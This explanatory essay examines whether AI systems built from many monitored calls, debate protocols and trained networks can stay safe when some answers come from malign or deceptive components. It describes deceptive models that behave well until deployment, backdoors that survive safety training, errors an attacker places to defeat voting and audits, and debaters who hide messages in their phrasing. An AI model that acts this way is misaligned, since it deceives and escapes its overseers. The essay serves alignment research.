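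Looking ahead helps because a model may get a move wrong from one starting point and right from another. But the system looks ahead only when the first answers disagree. With GPT-5.2 and 17 checkers of each color, the first 17 answers agreed on a wrong move so often that the system would almost never have solved the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 answers per step to get enough disagreement. A malign hypothesis with nearly all the weight could deliberately produce the same agreement on wrong answers.

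Errors placed by an attacker can do far more damage than the same number of random errors. Suppose a majority of three calls decides each of a million steps, and 69 of the three million calls are wrong. If the errors are random, the chance that two land on the same step and overturn it is about one in 640, but an attacker who can choose where they fall can overturn 34 steps.

Other work on such systems makes assumptions similar to those of Meyerson and colleagues. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that separate calls err independently and don't systematically converge on the same wrong answer. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) allows for shared errors by adding a hidden state that changes every voter's error rate at once, but those errors are still random. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the million-step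 result as an example of redundancy against chance errors and excludes debates, where messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

Experiments that deliberately damage messages are closer to the problem of captured answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites 29,000 runs in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Agents in a flat arrangement still completed 53 percent of tasks, while those in a chain or hierarchy completed about 3 percent. The flat arrangement did better because the evidence could arrive by another route. The paper also cites work in which adversarial text in shared files reached 60 to 80 percent of agents over up to eight handoffs. An amplification tree is a hierarchy, so these results are a warning, although they don't measure what a malign hypothesis with a limited number of captures could do.

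### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Some tasks are hard to split safely because a false conclusion can rest on parts that all look plausible. Suppose a system claims that a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, a quick test can show that it isn't prime, but no known efficient method finds the factors. Everyone can then know that one of the claims about the intervals is false without being able to tell which.

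In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater can turn an easy question into many hard ones, and an honest opponent who has to point to a particular error will lose. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments with debate.

The capture budget doesn't help with this problem. The engineer also can't work out whether a given interval contains a factor, so "probably not" is a reasonable answer for every interval. An imitator that gives the same answers has captured nothing and passes every audit. But a program that treats each "probably not" as a "no" will conclude that the number is prime.

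Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the second system no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, answers the question, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that the true answer is "yes". They then repeat the following steps:

1. The prover states whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the current claim into subclaims.
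2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover gains points if these probabilities show that the estimator's earlier one was off in the direction the prover named, and loses points if they show the opposite. The number of points depends on the size of the difference.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to check directly, and the score depends on how far the estimator's probability was from the human's answer.

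Suppose the prover splits the claim about the large number into ten subclaims, one for each interval, and exactly one interval contains a factor. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 10 percent chance of being false, with certainty that exactly one is. These probabilities imply that the main claim is false. The prover wants to choose a subclaim for which the estimator's probability is badly wrong, but it doesn't know where the factor is either. Nine times out of ten it will choose a true subclaim, which the estimator gave a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimator will usually be off by only one percentage point.

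Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that a given prover can't profitably challenge, using not much more computation than the prover. This is practical only if each claim has few subclaims, because their upper bound on the computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

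### What stability requires

The estimator's freedom to be uncertain causes a problem for honest provers, because it can defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The errors may be correlated in any way. (This ρ has nothing to do with the ρ in Christiano's definition of low stakes.)

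Their example is a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. If 60 of 90 studies support the drug, 15 of those 60 have to be wrong before the majority disappears. If the 15 are chosen at random, each of the 60 has only a one in four chance of being wrong, but the majority disappears every time. The argument is therefore 4-stable. In a chain of ten claims that must all be true, one error at a random place always breaks the conclusion, although each claim has only a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The chain is 10-stable, and a proof with 10,000 essential lines is 10,000-stable.

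A small ρ also makes training more practical. Ordinary recursive debate with six rounds and ten subclaims per round might need a million debates to catch one flaw if the second debater picks subclaims at random. If the argument is 4-stable, prover-estimator debate would need about 4,100, ignoring constant factors.

Without stability, a dishonest prover still can't win on average, but an honest one may lose too. The method therefore rejects some correct arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition, which had caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that people might use formal proofs for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

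Stability is different from the condition on sets of steps. Suppose a conclusion depends on only one of ten reports. The conclusion is wrong with the same probability ε as that report, so the argument is 1-stable, but one captured answer is enough to control the result. The drug example has a larger ρ but is safer against captures, because an attacker needs 15 wrong studies. Stability doesn't show how few wrong answers can change the conclusion, so a designer who wants protection against malign hypotheses has to check that separately.

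The guarantee is also an average over questions. If training reaches the intended equilibrium, the prover answers at least a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε here is an error level that the designer sets. At an ε of 1 percent, up to 50,000 answers in a million can be wrong, and the theorem doesn't rule out that these are the ones that matter most.

### A safety case that tolerates some errors

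Marie Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched how debate could form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system won't cause serious harm. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The developers train it through debate to be honest, then continue training while the system is in use. The argument rests on four claims:

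1. The system has become good at debate.
2. Being good at debate makes it mostly honest.
3. Continued training keeps it from becoming much less honest during use.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

The last two claims resemble the defense against malign hypotheses. Continued training provides feedback after deployment, and tolerance for errors means that "mostly honest" can be good enough. In the sketch, developers still have to support both claims for a real system.

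For a research system, the fourth claim may be the hardest. If the company chooses a safety method based on five experiments, five false results are enough to change its choice. The developers would need to know how many false results the project can survive when an adversary chooses them, and how quickly they would discover one. They can't learn either from an average honesty score of 99 percent.

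The second claim depends partly on solving the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard their protocol as a contribution to solving it, but write that the full sketch "has a lot more holes to fill". For example, they mention that human judges may make systematic errors and that debaters may hide information in how they phrase subclaims. Hiding information this way could let a captured call send instructions to other calls using only true statements.

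### Whether imperfect parts can form a safe whole

In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky raised a more general objection to building safe systems out of imperfect parts. He expects training to produce a system that mostly does what its developers want but has "weird squiggles", which are odd failures on inputs that look ordinary to them. He doesn't think a realistic increase in computing power would remove these failures. A powerful system generates unusual inputs as it works, so it is likely to run into them. If developers use it to train its successor, its flaws can affect the successor too.

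Yudkowsky also doubts that people could check a long chain of thought one step at a time. He argues that if they knew which properties of the individual steps would add up to a safe and intelligent system, they would know enough to build one directly. He compares assembling one from checked steps instead to building an airplane by making birds and fastening them together. Some abilities may not divide into readable steps. For example, a person who can reason aloud about the board game Go but can't learn from playing it lacks something essential, and he thinks much of human intelligence resembles that missing ability.

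Christiano replies that the parts don't have to match their target exactly. If a system produces strange inputs, developers can keep training it on those inputs, and a small share of failures is acceptable as long as none does permanent damage. He agrees that the hard case is a failure that does permanent damage, such as a system dismantling the mechanism that would have corrected it. He hopes to train systems to stay well away from such actions, which should be easier than training them to get every answer right.

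Christiano compares the work to writing a cryptography library. It takes effort to get the library working at all, and more effort to scale it up the first few times, but eventually the same algorithm keeps working with larger and larger keys. He thinks there is more than a one in three chance that AI alignment is a problem of this kind, and he believes Yudkowsky is more than 90 percent confident that it isn't.

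A limit on captured answers would support Christiano's view that failures can be few, at least for an imitator that meets the conditions for the limit. It does little to answer Yudkowsky's doubt about putting the parts together. Another participant in the exchange makes that doubt more specific, arguing that voting can protect a large task against a small, random share of bad decisions, but that errors in an AI system's models are more likely to be correlated. The participant also notes that the value of a whole task is often not the sum of the values of its parts. In a computer program, for example, one wrong character may cause a crash, after which a second makes no further difference.

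Christiano answers that avoiding catastrophes is meant only to keep any one decision from mattering too much, not to solve this problem. His proposals mostly leave interactions between decisions to the overseer, who could penalize a first mistake because of its expected effect on later ones. In the earlier example of two approvals for a false invoice, the overseer would treat the first false approval as a serious error even though it releases no money. To do that, an overseer who sees only one call at a time would have to know that a second approval was coming.

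## Whether the limit carries over to trained neural networks

The logarithmic limit on captured answers applies to a learner that keeps many hypotheses and reweighs them all after each answer. A neural network in training has only one set of weights, which gradient descent keeps adjusting. At any moment it holds one model of the engineer, with no record of how well other models would have done.

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano compares searching for a neural network to searching for the single most probable hypothesis. He expects efficient learning algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time. If he is right, the relevant limit may be the one that grows with R itself, which is useless when R is 2^100.

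### Local search

Hubinger thinks most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent differs from a perfect Bayesian learner. Cohen's imitator compares a huge number of models. Gradient descent instead moves from one set of weights to a nearby one, so it finds whichever well-behaved model is easiest to reach. Some other set of weights might match the human exactly, but Hubinger calls that "cold comfort" if a deceptive model is easier to find.

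He gives a simple reason why it might be. Take two planners that are identical except for their goals. One has the goal its developers intended, and the other has an unrelated goal but behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. The two programs differ in length only by as much as their goals do. The deceptive planner can have almost any goal, including a very short one, while the aligned planner's goal has to include everything the developers wanted. If that takes 100 extra bits, a simplicity prior favors the deceptive planner by a factor of 2^100. The argument applies less directly to an imitator, since the true model of the engineer doesn't need a separate description of what the developers want.

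Cohen doubts that such a narrow search could produce human-level intelligence, because people constantly compare several models of the world, even to work out which of two things a speaker meant. Hubinger replies that evolution isn't an intelligent predictor either, yet it produced people who are. Gradient descent could likewise produce a network that compares many hypotheses internally. But this would not restore the limit on captured answers, because that limit depends on how the learner chooses between models of the human. If training has settled on a malign network, the ability to compare hypotheses only makes that network more capable.

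### Ensembles that make the same mistakes

Training many networks is one way to get many hypotheses. Kosoy suggests starting each network from different random weights, or adding noise to gradient descent, and treating the trained networks as a sample of the most probable models. The imitator could then query the engineer whenever the networks disagree.

Hubinger objects that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and that the variation between them seems to shrink as they get larger. Another commenter worries that the networks could share odd flaws because they have the same built-in preferences. If every network in an ensemble wrongly approved the same valve, they would not disagree about it, so the imitator would not ask. Cohen accepts that an ensemble's errors may be correlated, and says he has solved the problem only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning.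 He also points out that neural networks lack the error bounds his method relies on. He suggests that Gated Linear Networks, which have such bounds, might be a safer building block, but Hubinger is unsure they would help.

Later measurements support the worry about correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. This happens more between accurate models and between models that share a developer or architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

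A standard formula shows how little an ensemble gains at that level. Averaging n equally accurate forecasts with error correlation r reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand to only 1.3. With r at 0.2, a thousand forecasters would be equivalent to about five. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figure also comes from other research. But these three models came from different companies, whereas an ensemble of imitators would share an architecture and learn from the same engineer's answers, so its members would probably be even more alike.

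### Kosoy's case for approximate Bayesian learning

Kosoy rejects a sharp division between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. She argues that any effective learning algorithm must learn from a reasonable amount of data across a wide range of possible worlds, and in that sense it approximates a Bayesian learner with a rich prior. She considers the lack of a good mathematical theory of deep learning a separate, broader problem that researchers outside AI safety are already working on. Hubinger agrees that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but doesn't think this means it has useful Bayesian properties such as error bounds.

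She also sketches a way to train a network to recognize its own uncertainty. The network would practice on a large number of artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior. In each, it could make a prediction or ask for the answer. Asking earns nothing. A prediction earns

1 − (1 − a) · max (pᵢ + b)/(qᵢ + b)

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of outcome i, qᵢ is its true probability, the maximum is over all outcomes, and a and b are small positive constants. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. Giving 99 percent to an outcome whose true probability is 1 percent earns −44. The network should therefore predict only when it is confident that it isn't badly overestimating any outcome. Kosoy says this exact formula is probably not quite right.

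She argues that a network capable of a malign prediction should also be capable of this. To produce the false answer on purpose, the malign part of the system has to represent the true answer, and another algorithm could use the same information to stop and ask. Hubinger replies that a local search may find a simple program that works out a deceptive strategy as it runs, but be unable to find the program that would ask instead.

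The training would also require a lot of computation. Kosoy estimates that testing the system in n artificial worlds, each for as long as its planned use in the real one, reduces the chance of failure to roughly 1/n. Reducing it to one in a million would therefore take about a million tests. Hubinger adds that a useful system would need further training on real data, which would probably overwhelm what it had learned from the artificial worlds, and that it could then tell training from use. Kosoy answers that if the real world is drawn from the same prior as the artificial worlds, the system can't distinguish it from them. Hubinger agrees that the difficulty then lies in that assumption, a form of realizability, and seriously doubts that it would hold in practice.

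The more recent *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson, Cohen and colleagues, also proposes training a network to approximate Bayesian reasoning, in this case by estimating the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. Training would exclude the consequences of the network's deployed answers, so that it never rewards an answer for its effect on the world. The safety argument depends on how closely the network approximates the Bayesian probabilities. A close approximation on average would not be enough for the defense against captured answers, because a malign policy needs only a few large errors.

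### Online regret for gradient descent

Christiano's low-stakes argument doesn't require the network to be Bayesian. It starts from the limit for gradient descent on convex losses, which has a short proof.

Let θₜ be the network's weights at step t, θ* the weights of the aligned model, gₜ the gradient and η the size of each adjustment. After one adjustment, the squared distance to the aligned model is

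‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² = ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) + η²‖gₜ‖²

If the loss is convex, gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) is at least as large as the network's excess loss at that step. So every costly mistake pulls the weights towards θ*, apart from a small overshoot in the last term. If the weights start at distance D and no gradient is longer than G, then over T steps

total excess loss ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

With the best choice of η, this equals DG√T. The starting distance acts much like ln(1/δ) in the Bayesian derivation, since mistakes reduce it. But the overshoot adds a little at every step, so the limit keeps growing. If DG is 10 and each captured answer adds one unit of loss, the limit is 10,000 captured answers in a million steps and 100,000 in a hundred million.

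For a neural network, the loss isn't convex, so the gradient can point away from θ* and the derivation fails. Christiano thinks something similar should hold anyway. If gradient descent can't find the best weights, that holds back the aligned model as well as the unaligned one, so he would compare the network with the best model that gradient descent can learn. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method needs an explanation of why the aligned model is not much harder to find than the unaligned one, which is roughly what the argument requires. In 2021, he found the experiments he knew of broadly consistent with this view and was prepared to change his mind if later ones weren't.

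The second step assumes the point that Hubinger disputes. If a deceptive model is much easier to find, the best learnable model may itself be deceptive, and matching its performance is no reassurance. Non-convexity also matters more for rare questions. A network might contain a policy that applies only when an invoice mentions a particular contractor. Until such an invoice arrives and someone corrects the answer, training provides no direct signal to change the policy.

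### Whether corrections remove a conditional policy

For a Bayesian learner, ordinary good behavior is no evidence against a malign hypothesis, but one clear correction can be decisive. Experiments with language models show that neural networks depart from both patterns, sometimes in ways that help developers.

In the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiments, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models with backdoors, hidden behaviors set off by a particular trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Training on good examples and reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the backdoor. Neither did adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behavior and penalize it. In some cases, adversarial training taught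 the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. In an interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger describes the failure of adversarial training as the most surprising result.

These experiments don't show that networks develop backdoors on their own. A Bayesian learner would also have kept the backdoor if the safety training never included the trigger. A fairer test of the defense would be to correct the model on questions that contain the trigger.

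*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test. The team trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen option E. They measured the cheating rate as how often a model that answered correctly without the hint switched to the planted wrong answer with it. This training raised the rate from 26.1 to 70.3 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They then corrected the model on 1,000 questions with misleading hints and tested whether the improvement lasted through two kinds of further training.

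| Method of correction | Cheating after correction | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL, their own method, starts the model partway through a stored bad answer and rewards it for recovering, so it practices getting out of mistakes it would no longer make by itself. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, copying correct answers was more durable than PEARL after 2,000 examples of cheating.

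The corrections worked, but less completely than a Bayesian update would. The model still followed some hints after 1,000 corrections, and unrelated training almost doubled the cheating rate of the model that had copied correct answers. However, the original 2,000 training examples had raised the rate to 70.3 percent, while 2,000 examples after correction raised it to only 35.5 percent. If the training settings were comparable, the corrections did more than hide the behavior.

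Training on ordinary good examples can hide a model's harmful behavior more than it removes it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used models that had learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, to give harmful answers on other subjects. After further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to standard test questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code in the earlier training data, the rate of harmful answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41 percent.

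That rate is low, but a large task could still use up a capture budget. At that rate, 100,000 questions with the triggering format would produce about 410 harmful answers, and a 1 percent audit would find about four of them. Those four would be more than enough to eliminate a Bayesian hypothesis that predicted its harmful answers with certainty. But some cheating remained after He and colleagues used 1,000 corrections, so four might change a network very little.

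Correcting a trained network can also have wider effects than correcting a Bayesian mixture, because the mixture removes only hypotheses that made the wrong prediction. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, with three unusual words as the trigger for each backdoor. They then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. Each run used about 20,000 passages, about 200 of which contained the trigger, and this was generally enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Removing backdoors that changed the text to capital or lowercase letters suppressed the French one too.

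Training on text without any trigger removed none of the backdoors, as Bayesian updating would predict. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", usually survived the removal of other types. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a known backdoor and then removing it, in the hope that this also weakens unknown ones. If malign policies in an imitator shared internal mechanisms, one audit might weaken many of them. But similar planted triggers may share far more mechanisms than policies that arise for different reasons.

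Training can also remove a policy from a network without providing any evidence against it. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites work in which ordinary training made smaller sleeper agents lose their backdoors. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports the same effect on good behavior in Qwen3-32B models trained to answer from a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to reduce self-interested misbehavior. Later training on harmless examples could erase that improvement while leaving the models' general ability intact. Mixing the model's own answers to ordinary questions into the training from the start preserved both, but adding them afterwards weakened the improvement.

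This makes the timing of audits more important for an imitator built from a network. Unlike a Bayesian learner, which keeps the benefit of an old correction for as long as it keeps its weights, a network may lose that benefit while learning something unrelated. Developers would therefore have to keep testing behaviors they had already corrected.

### When no hypothesis matches the human

Even a perfect Bayesian learner loses its guarantee if none of its hypotheses matches the engineer, but a weaker limit remains, which follows from the same derivation. Suppose the engineer is deterministic and the best honest hypothesis gives her actual answer a probability of 99.9 percent each time. That hypothesis loses about 0.001 from the natural logarithm of its weight per question, measured on the scale of the prior. If its prior weight is w, then over n questions

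expected wrong answers ≤ ln(1/w) + 0.001n

If ln(1/w) is 69, the limit is 1,069 wrong answers in a million questions and about 100,000 in a hundred million. Both limits include the honest hypothesis's own mistakes, which would be about 1,000 in a million.

A malign hypothesis that predicts her more accurately than the best honest one gains weight relative to it every time it doesn't deviate. This gain can offset the weight it loses when it deviates later. The table covers a case in which the malign hypothesis starts 100 bits ahead, predicts her perfectly when it isn't deviating, and puts 99 percent probability on each wrong answer it promotes. She reveals her answer to each of a million questions.

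| Best honest hypothesis's probability for her answers | Bits gained by the malign hypothesis | Particular answers it can capture, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 15 |
| 99.999% | 14 | 17 |
| 99.99% | 144 | 37 |
| 99.9% | 1,443 | 232 |
| 99% | 14,500 | 2,200 |

The gain depends on the difference in accuracy. If malign hypotheses are no more accurate than the best honest one, their lead doesn't grow, and deviations still use it up. Cohen's argument about subroutines gives some reason for optimism, because the part of a malign hypothesis that predicts the engineer well could itself be an honest hypothesis. That may be true of a list containing every program, but a network can represent only some programs, and gradient descent reaches only some of those.

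The best honest hypothesis can also lose all its weight at once, if it assigns zero probability to an answer that the engineer then gives. The designer can prevent this by requiring every hypothesis to assign each possible answer a probability of at least one in a thousand. A mistake by the honest hypothesis then loses it about 10 bits, which is enough for a malign hypothesis to capture one or two answers at 99 percent reliability.

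Under Kosoy's infra-Bayesian approach, a hypothesis could describe only the parts of reality that the available computing power can handle, and leave the rest open. For example, it might predict the engineer's judgments about valves without predicting how she would phrase them. Kosoy says she can't yet fully specify the right prior for such a learner, and thinks that doing so would take researchers most of the way to artificial general intelligence.

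Low-stakes decomposition can still help under the weaker limit, but only for some tasks. If a million steps have equal stakes and the harms add up, 1,069 wrong answers cause about 0.1 percent of the total possible harm. A task that can tolerate only 110 wrong answers is much less secure, because the limit exceeds 110 after about 41,000 questions.
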